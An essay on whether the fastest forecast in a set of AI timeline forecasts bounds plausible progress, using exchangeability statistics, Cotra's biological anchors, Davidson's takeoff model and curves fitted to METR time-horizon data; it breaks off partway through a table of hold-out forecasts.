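# Does the most extreme model in a set of AI forecasts mark the limit of plausible progress?

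## What the extreme of a set of forecasts can tell us

AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve after that. Researchers produce them using mathematical models, expert surveys and judgment, and the answers differ by decades. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Anyone who has to prepare for AGI needs some way to use forecasts that disagree. An obvious one is to collect several and plan for the fastest as the worst case.

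Suppose a planner did this in 2023. In that year Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, set out five model-based forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The fastest was a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with brains and with evolution. Its median date was 2052. A model of when computers could emulate a human brain had a median of 2064, and the other three, which reason from broad historical patterns, had medians after 2100. The planner writes down 2052. (Most forecasts have moved earlier since, but the mistake here does not depend on the dates.)

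An ensemble is a finite set of forecasts of the same quantity, and each forecast is a member. The extreme member is the one with the fastest progress or, for a planner worried about slow progress, the slowest. The tail is the far end of a probability distribution, here very fast or very slow AI progress. Coverage compares how often outcomes fall inside a stated range with how often the forecaster claimed they would. If ranges stated with 90% confidence contain the outcome 60% of the time, their coverage is poor.

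Making sure that every forecast in a set predicts the same quantity is harder than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was largely drafted by language models, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. When a set mixes targets like these, the fastest forecast may be the one with the easiest target.

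### A median is not a worst case

The planner's worst case, 2052, is the median of Cotra's model, so even if the model is right, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. In Epoch AI's table, the same model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, which puts its 5th percentile (the date with a 1-in-20 chance of an earlier arrival) before 2030. Three of the other four models also have 10th percentiles earlier than 2052. Epoch's staff averaged the five models, weighting each by how much they trusted it, and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2032, twenty years before the planner's date.

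Individual forecasters have wide distributions too. Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks it is a mistake to plan around any one number from such a wide distribution, and this seems right. A planner who wants to consider fast progress should at least use the early end of a forecaster's distribution.

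### Where the members come from

A single model can produce a whole ensemble of forecasts through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a forecaster draws the inputs at random, runs the equations, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the model's inputs when its equations are taken as given. The spread does not reflect structural error, which is error in the equations themselves or in what they omit. More draws will not reveal structural error because changing the parameters cannot correct it.

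Comparing models with different equations reveals some of this structural error, which is why climate scientists run many models. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts that they have not been able to identify the best one from the historical record. But if every model leaves out the same process, the disagreement between them won't reveal the omission.

People are a third source of forecasts, and they can allow for things that no model includes. In Epoch AI's review, three of the five judgment-based forecasts had medians between 2039 and 2043, earlier than the fastest model's forecast. Epoch suggested that the forecasters were using information or reasoning that none of the explicit models included.

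Eli Lifland, who forecasts with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, openly makes such allowances. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in April 2025 two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model was a poor framework or missed some factors, and some to other approaches that gave later dates. By January 2026, he placed the full automation of coding about a year and a half later than a newer model did. He placed AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier than that model did, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. So one forecaster can judge that structural errors make some of a model's dates too early and others too late.

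Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the arithmetic for doubts of this kind. A model's probability for an event X holds only if the argument behind it, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model in a set gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving before some early date. A planner thinks the models are 80% likely to be sound, and would give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then if they are not. The planner's overall probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, and most of that comes from the case where the models fail. When a model's stated probability is tiny, almost any doubt about the model should raise the planner's estimate above it. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt also pulls the estimate down when the stated probability is close to 1. A planner who distrusts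 a confident forecast of very fast progress should therefore think such progress less likely than the forecast does, or more likely if the forecast confidently denies it.

### Three possible answers

The extreme member might be a usable bound. Reality then seldom goes past it, and whoever prepares for it has prepared for nearly everything.

The most extreme forecast might show only the minimum width of the uncertainty. In that case, outcomes that far out deserve a plan, and outcomes further out may too. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) interpret the spread of climate models this way, because the models share methods and defects.

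The most extreme forecast might also overshoot the limit of plausible progress. A model may be extreme because of a bad equation or an input that nobody would defend, and a planner who relies on it then spends money preparing for an implausible future.

Each of the three is true of some ensembles. Which one applies to a given ensemble depends mostly on how the real outcome relates to its members' forecasts, and in one case we can work this out exactly.

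### When reality is like one more member

Take M members and add the true outcome, which makes M + 1 values. Suppose that nothing known in advance distinguishes the true one from the rest. Statisticians then call the values exchangeable. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, describe the assumption as indifference over labels: shuffle the names on the values and nobody's expectations change. It follows that each of the M + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. One of them is reality. So

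P(reality exceeds every member) = 1/(M + 1).

The chance that actual progress is faster than every member forecasts (or, for arrival dates, that arrival is earlier) is 1/6, or 17%, for 5 members, 5% for 19, and about 2% for 51. The chance that progress is slower than every member forecasts is the same, so with five members, reality falls outside the range a third of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the shape of the distribution, as long as there are no ties. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains how to use the same fact about ranks to build prediction regions with guaranteed coverage.

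Even in this favourable case, the fastest of five forecasts is a weak bound. A planner who wants a bound that progress will exceed only one time in twenty needs nineteen forecasts. The rule also gives only the chance that progress will exceed the fastest forecast, not by how much.

Two details of the condition are easy to get wrong. First, the members do not have to be independent of each other. They can agree closely, provided that reality agrees with them just as closely. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) gives the requirement for weather ensembles: the members must be exchangeable with the true state as well as with each other. (Weather forecasters can check this with a rank histogram, a chart of where the truth fell among the ordered members on many past occasions; it should come out flat, as *GenCast* (2023) explains.)

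Second, each member has to be one possible outcome, like a single simulated week of weather, so medians do not qualify. If five forecasters had the same perfectly calibrated distribution, their medians would coincide, and the actual date would be earlier than all five half the time rather than one time in six. To use the rule on published AI forecasts, a planner would have to draw one date at random from each forecaster's distribution and use those dates instead of the medians.

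### Why AI forecasts rarely meet the condition

Williamson and Sansom explain that reality would be exchangeable with a set of models only if the models did not systematically omit any real process that would make the world's behaviour distinguishable from theirs. They do not believe this of climate models, and they note that a single acknowledged shared bias or missing process is enough to show that the usual method understates uncertainty. Models of AI progress do no better by this standard. Lifland lists things his team's model leaves out, and in doing so admits that reality is not just another run of it.

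AI forecasts also overlap in their equations. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) builds on Cotra's model to model takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability. Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), has at its core semi-endogenous growth equations, in which research drives progress while each further advance gets harder to find. Davidson's model uses the same type of equations. According to *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), both models also take the computation needed for AGI from Cotra's method. If a set counts Cotra, Davidson and GATE as three members, an error in that one estimate can make all three forecasts wrong.

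Forecasters who extrapolate trends also rely heavily on the same few public data series, chiefly those of Epoch AI and of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Sarma and colleagues criticise the field for drawing on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they advise planners against treating each forecast as an independent data point. Yet the same report counts the general shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears across "independent" methods. Agreement between methods strengthens the evidence only to the extent that they can fail separately, and a surprise in one widely used trend would change the results of several at once.

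Forecasters also influence each other by reading each other's work and talking. The AI Futures Project's history of its members' views gives two examples. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. Lifland moved his to 2035 in mid-2024, at least in part from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Readers also often defer to the same people. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey that asked 91 users of two forums whose views on timelines they relied on. The respondents' own views and Cotra's each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. People ought to update on good arguments, but ten forecasters who have all accepted the same argument will all be wrong if it is wrong.

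### A worked example of shared error

Suppose ten models' forecasts of the speed of AI progress scatter around a common centre with a standard deviation of 1, in some suitable unit. Suppose also that the actual speed scatters around the same centre with a standard deviation of 2, because it depends on factors that all the models leave out. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) sets out this structure for climate models. It represents each model as a shared mean plus its own residual, and the truth as tied to the shared mean but with a separate discrepancy.

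Suppose both distributions are normal. If reality turns out at r, the chance that one member lies below it is Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance that all ten do is Φ(r) to the tenth power. Averaging this over the possible values of r gives a 23% chance that reality exceeds all ten members. If reality had been exchangeable with the members, the chance would have been 1/11, or 9%.

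More members of the same kind help, but slowly:

| Members | Chance that reality exceeds all of them, if exchangeable | Same chance, if reality has twice the members' spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Having ten times as many members cuts the risk to about a tenth in the exchangeable column, but only halves it in the other. Reducing the risk to 5% takes nineteen exchangeable members, but more than a thousand of the other kind.

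Averaging the members does not help the planner much either. Each member's error is the sum of its own residual, with variance 1, and the shared discrepancy, with variance 4, so any two members' errors have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the upper limit on that number for equally correlated experts as 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here. Ten members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

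Forecasts in an ensemble often share assumptions that limit how fast they can be. The reasoning so far has ignored such limits, so a large enough ensemble would eventually include a very fast forecast. Suppose every modeller assumes that spending on chips can grow only so quickly, and this keeps all members within 2 units of the centre. The real outcome has a standard deviation of 2 units, so it exceeds that limit 15.9% of the time. Adding more runs therefore can't bring the chance of the real outcome being faster than every forecast below 15.9%. A physical constraint that applies to the world as well as the models would give the planner a real bound, but that bound would not depend on the number of forecasts.

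If the two spreads are swapped, so that the members have a standard deviation of 2 and reality has a standard deviation of 1, the fastest member tends to overshoot. This might happen if modellers draw their inputs from ranges much wider than the evidence supports. Reality then exceeds all ten members only about 2% of the time. On average, the fastest member is about three of reality's standard deviations above the centre, a speed that reality reaches about once in a thousand times. Adding members makes the overshoot worse, because each one is another chance to draw an implausibly high speed.

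The planner cannot tell from the ten forecasts which of these situations applies. In both, the forecasts are ten numbers scattered around a centre, and they don't show how the spread of real outcomes compares with their own. A long record of past forecasts and outcomes would show this, but Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. The remaining option for AI is slower: examining each set of models to find what its members have in common and which outcomes none of them could have produced.

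## Biological anchors: an error shared by every member

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made an ensemble of six estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system and gave each one a probability. The largest is about ten trillion times the smallest. Cotra turned all six into dates using the same few trends, and one of those trends was much too slow. The truth could therefore lie outside the range of dates, even though a planner might expect such a wide spread to contain it and might treat the lowest estimate as the fast limit.

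The method treats computation as the key bottleneck to AI progress, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Cotra asked how many FLOP a transformative system would need with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them.

### Six estimates of the requirement

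Three of the anchors start from the human brain. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as many. From this she estimated its size at roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Her formula for the cost of training is

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the system performs in a "subjective second", roughly the time it takes to do as much thinking as a human does in a second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds. It is short for a system that predicts the next word, which gets feedback almost at once, but a system that learns to run research projects might have to wait months for feedback. The other factors multiply to about 10^30, so an H of 30,000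 seconds, or about eight hours, gives a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra described H as her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three anchors. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to about 32 years.

The genome anchor still assumes that the model uses about as much computation to run as the brain, but takes its number of parameters from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because machines need many more examples than people do. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. With about 10^21 small animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41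 FLOP.

Cotra's weights for the six anchors add up to 90%. The other 10% goes to the possibility that the requirement is higher than any anchor predicts. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. When she calculated dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was higher than every anchor's prediction.

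She reserved no probability for requirements below the anchors, and she trimmed the low end of the distributions. She set the probability of a requirement under 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest published training run at the time, to about zero, and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. She argued that companies could already afford such runs, so if one were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative system already. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

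This argument seems sound for the methods of 2020, but it does not rule out later methods that need much less compute. Cotra left that possibility to her forecast of algorithmic progress, so any progress faster than the anchors suggested had to be accounted for there.

### Turning a requirement into a date

Cotra combined the requirement with three trends. She expected the computation that a dollar buys to double every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars to about $1 billion in 2025, and then to double every two years until it reached a limit set by the size of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the requirement in that year is no more than the computation somebody would buy.

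This calculation uses a probability distribution for the computation required but a single projection for the computation somebody would buy, so nearly all of the spread in Cotra's dates comes from the requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for the requirement covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, and that by her own account she spent most of her time on it and relatively little on the trends.

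The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, with a median of 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra also tried more aggressive and more conservative inputs, and found medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that two years later she had moved her own forecast to 2040, the early end of that range.

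### Scoring the inputs

In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's takeoff model, comparing its inputs with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Alexander made the same comparison for Cotra. He found that she and Davidson had both been close on spending and the price of computation but had left out the growing length of training runs. Altogether, the actual computation used in the largest runs grew about 3.6x a year.

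The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 1.3x more productive each year, while Epoch estimated 3.0x. Effective compute, which is real computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew about 10.7x a year by Epoch's figures.

To see what this does to the dates, suppose that growth rates stay constant. The waiting time for an anchor is

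T = log(R/C) / log(g × a),

where R is the anchor's requirement, C is the computation in the largest run today, g is the yearly growth in real computation and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. Take an anchor that lies ten orders of magnitude away. With g at 3.6 and a at 1.3, effective compute grows 4.7x a year and the wait is 14.9 years. With a at the measured 3.0, it is 9.7 years.

The anchors differ only in R, which appears in the top half of the fraction. Algorithmic progress is in the bottom half, so correcting it shortens every wait by the same 35%. The table applies this to all six anchors, starting from a run of 10^23 FLOP in 2020. (These are not Cotra's own dates, since her growth rates change over time.)

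| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Wait if algorithms gain 1.3x a year | Wait if they gain 3.0x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 7.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 11.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 15.6 years | 10.2 years |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 17.1 years | 11.1 years |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 22.4 years | 14.6 years |
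| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 26.9 years | 17.5 years |
| Above every anchor | 10% | Not estimated | None this century | None this century |

The spread between anchors did not protect against this error, because any further anchor Cotra added would have been late by the same proportion.

She did vary algorithmic progress slightly between anchors, using halving times that correspond to gains of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. If each anchor keeps its own rate, the correction shortens the waits by 31% to 38%, so the variation makes almost no difference. All of her rates came from the same small body of evidence, and all were far below 3x.

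A very wide range can contain the right answer by luck. At the measured rate, the wait under the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, is 11.1 years. That is inside the uncorrected range of 7.5 to 26.9 years, but only because the range includes the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. The lifetime anchor's requirement is probably too low, since training runs reached its median around 2025 at the measured rates and transformative AI did not follow. If a planner used that anchor as a bound, the bound has held so far, but probably only because the low requirement offset a trend that was too slow.

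### Why the estimate was too low

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required fell by half every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

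She then assumed slower progress than this. She argued that researchers had been competing directly on that image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure the compute needed to train a transformative system, let alone optimise it. Progress on such a system would have to come indirectly, and might require solving several separate problems.

Alexander says the error went the other way because the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the task. Later research found that it can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the compute needed for an easy task like matching AlexNet, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier.

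Most of the error came from the study rather than from Cotra's adjustment. If she had used the study's 1.7x unchanged, the wait for ten orders of magnitude would have been 12.8 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about two of the roughly five years between 9.7 and 14.9, and the study accounts for about three.

Cotra also capped total algorithmic progress over the century at about 100x for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and at between 1,000x and 100,000x for the others. Epoch's estimate of 3.0x a year compounds to 243x over five years. If that rate carries over to transformative systems, which she had reason to doubt, progress had passed the cap for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by 2025.

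A ceiling like this can make an input seem hardly to matter when only its growth rate is tested. The medium-horizon anchor assumed that algorithms improve by 1.4x a year, up to a ceiling of 1,000x. With real computation growing 3.6x a year, the wait is 16.2 years. If algorithms instead improve by 3.0x a year and the ceiling is kept as a hard stop, they reach it after about six years. Only real computation grows after that, so the wait is still 15.2 years. Removing the ceiling as well shortens it to 11.1 years.

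### What Davidson's model changed

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra also worked, Davidson examined how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

Davidson's model mainly adds feedback to Cotra's, in which algorithms and hardware improve on a fixed schedule. In Davidson's, they improve in response to research, and AI systems do a growing share of that research as they become more capable. Investment also grows faster once AI is obviously valuable. The equations for these changes strongly affect the fast tail, and later models also use them. According to Alexander, the changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

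Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement, and before feedback sets in, his algorithms improved at about the same 1.3x a year. The ten-year gap between the two models' dates therefore did not reflect possible errors in these shared assumptions, though a planner might have taken it as a fair measure of the uncertainty. Crox estimated that effective compute in the model grew about 2.5x a year, while Epoch's data at the time implied about 12x. Feedback does not explain the difference, because AI systems had contributed little to research in those years.

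Crox then ran Davidson's model with new inputs. The model originally gave a date of around 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. Epoch's growth rates alone moved this to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If so, full automation is closer than Davidson thought, and the compute requirement falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. The growth rates are based on measurements, though Crox had to make some choices in fitting them to the model. The 2.5% estimate is a much less certain judgment, and he acknowledged that the true share could lie well outside the range he considered.

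The inherited requirement affects the speed of takeoff as well as its date. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year. With a median of 10^31, he would have put that chance at 40%. If the requirement is too high, a planner who uses the model will overestimate both the time until AI arrives and the length of takeoff.

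### In Cotra's defence

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment, and that some readers would reasonably prefer to adjust the other way. She knew of only one other paper that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically. The report's own warnings were reason not to treat 2052 as a firm date.

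It is also too early to say that the forecast failed, because only its inputs can be checked so far. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and that year has not come. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but that is also a prediction, and the requirement could still turn out to be much higher than the anchors suggest.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers a broader defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He grants that the method leaves out things that are almost certain to matter. A breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner, as could a loop in which profitable applications attract investment that speeds up research. A shortage of suitable training data could delay it for a long time. He still considers the method useful for showing which probabilities are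 hard to defend. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and had trouble seeing how anyone could go below 25%. He thought the chance by 2036 was at least 10%, and found anything above 50% equally hard to understand.

The error affects these two bounds in opposite ways. The bound for 2060 depends on computation being plentiful by then, so faster growth strengthens it. The upper bound for 2036 depends partly on computation being scarce. Karnofsky argued that if long-horizon training proves necessary, it is hard to imagine having enough computation for it by that year. At the growth rates Epoch measured, computation would reach the long-horizon requirement 14.6 years after 2020, in late 2034. Spending may well slow before then, and the shortage of data could still cause delay. But the trends that made 50% look too high were the ones Cotra had researched least.

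### Testing the shared inputs

A planner can look for a shared error without knowing the outcome. The planner first lists every input and marks those that all members share, including ceilings and starting values, then changes each shared input to another value that an informed critic would defend and recalculates every member. If all the dates move in the same direction by a similar proportion, the spread between members doesn't reflect the uncertainty in that input, which has to be added separately.

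Cotra's model also fails this test on the slow side. After 2025, her assumptions about spending and prices imply that real computation grows by only 1.87x a year. At that rate, ten orders of magnitude take 26 years instead of 14.9 if algorithms improve by 1.3x a year, and more than 13 years even if they improve by 3.0x. A collapse in AI investment would delay all six anchors at once, just as fast algorithmic progress brings them all forward.

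Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he believed, and getting a median of around 2030 without any new equations. The change reflected parameter uncertainty alone, but an ensemble captures that only for the parameters its members vary.

The test is limited because somebody has to choose the alternative values. The studies Cotra knew of in 2020 implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.9x to 1.3x a year. With real computation growing 3.6x a year, a gain of ten orders of magnitude would take 12.0 to 15.2 years at those rates, compared with 9.7 years at the rate Epoch later measured. A careful planner using those studies would have found that algorithmic progress moved every date, but would not have tested a rate as high as Epoch's. Having seen how much depended on so little evidence, the planner could have set aside some probability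 for progress faster than any study had found, as Cotra did for requirements above her highest anchor.

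## Curves fitted to AI task length: what each family of curves rules out

Nobody can check Cotra's dates yet, but forecasters can check predictions of METR's time horizons whenever a new model comes out. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It has grown from a few seconds in 2019 to many hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, whose models also use time horizons, has called METR's tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasters extend the trend by fitting a curve to METR's measurements, and several kinds of curve pass close to the same points but then diverge. These curves form an ensemble, and the choice of equation for each one determines in advance whether its forecast allows progress to stop or speed up.

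### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR's suite grew to 228 tasks in January 2026. Nearly all of them are software tasks, and a program marks each answer. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), several engineers make timed attempts at each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually more than once.

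For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), the form used in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. So a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the system is reliable on two-hour tasks.

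Release dates play no part in any of this. They come in only when somebody plots the horizons over time and chooses a curve.

### Three families of curve

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, using a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon. The line explained 98% of the variation, and they concluded that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Because an exponential has a constant doubling time, it rules out progress that levels off or has a shortening doubling time. A forecaster who is unsure of the doubling time can produce thousands of different exponentials, but the spread between them reflects only parameter uncertainty.

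An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential, becomes nearly straight, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard version is symmetrical, so it reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. This family rules out any horizon above the ceiling, at any date.

A faster-than-exponential curve has doubling times that shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The infinite series of doublings then takes 207/0.1 = 2,070 days, so the curve passes every possible task length in under six years. Such a curve rules out both a slowdown and steady growth. METR tried one member of the family, a hyperbola, and found that the exponential fitted the data much better.

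With a few years of noisy data, the three families of curves can be hard to tell apart, because they differ most in their predictions for future years.

### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR had dismissed the S-curve too quickly. METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper's date.

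They also offered a reason for a plateau. Their second model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part covers gains from more data, larger models and ordinary training. The reasoning part covers gains from training models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the parts multiply, rapid growth from a new technology can hide the flattening of an old one, and the total looks exponential for longer than either part. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point of the base part at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning part at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

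The model allows for only two technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curve must level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will come. The ceiling is therefore an assumption about future inventions that the horizon data can't confirm.

Their evidence on fit is weaker than it looks. They compared curves by the average squared error in minutes, and the plain sigmoid scored 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise exactly that error, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models, since an estimate for GPT-2 that is off by a factor of two is wrong by only a second or so. A version of the two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the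 reasoning part is set near zero, yet it scored much worse, at 2,875, because they had fitted it to a different target. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

### Did the next models break through the ceiling?

Ge and colleagues published no ceilings or intervals, so they gave no range for a result to fall outside. The ceilings can still be worked out roughly.

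The plain sigmoid reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. METR measured OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, at 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released a month after it, at 110, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR put it at 4 hours 50 minutes, above that ceiling. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cited this figure on 3 January, five weeks before the date on the preprint, so the curve was already out of date when it appeared.

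The two-part model is harder to disprove. If it follows METR's trend until July 2026, it reaches about 400 minutes by then. The reasoning part is about halfway up at that point, so if the base part has nearly finished growing, the total can at most double again. That puts the plateau very roughly between 7 and 14 hours. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, on which o3 scores 121 minutes instead of 92, and on that scale the upper figure becomes about 18 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, which is far above the two-part model's prediction for that month but not clearly above its plateau. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but this doesn't show that it passed the upper figure of 18 hours.

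Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the paper first in a hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of official forecasts that kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off. Alexander agrees that every exponential flattens eventually, but objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they make the forecast. For someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's Law, which holds that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, one common form of the rule puts the chance that it ends within another t years at t/(T + t). Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

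This is a little harsh on Ge and colleagues, who called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. The rule's result also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Horizons seem to have grown faster since about 2024, and if that counts as a new trend, T is 2 and the chance of a change within two years is 50%. Lindy's Law does not give the direction of the change either, so a trend may end because growth speeds up.

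### Testing a curve on results it has not seen

A hold-out test is the usual way to avoid judging a curve by the data it was fitted to. The forecaster fits the curve to results up to some date, extends it without further adjustment, and compares it with later results. For example, a forecast could start from o3, at 121 minutes in April 2025, and predict the result for Opus 4.6, 295 days later. With a doubling time of D days, the forecast is 121 × 2^(295/D) minutes.

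Extrapolating at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives a task length of 325 minutes for Opus 4.6, less than half the 719 minutes METR measured. But Kwa and colleagues had also noticed a faster recent trend, with a doubling about every four months, which gives 665 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes two more rates, published in August 2025, six months before the result.

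| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Measured result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 207 days | 5 h 25 min | 2.2 |
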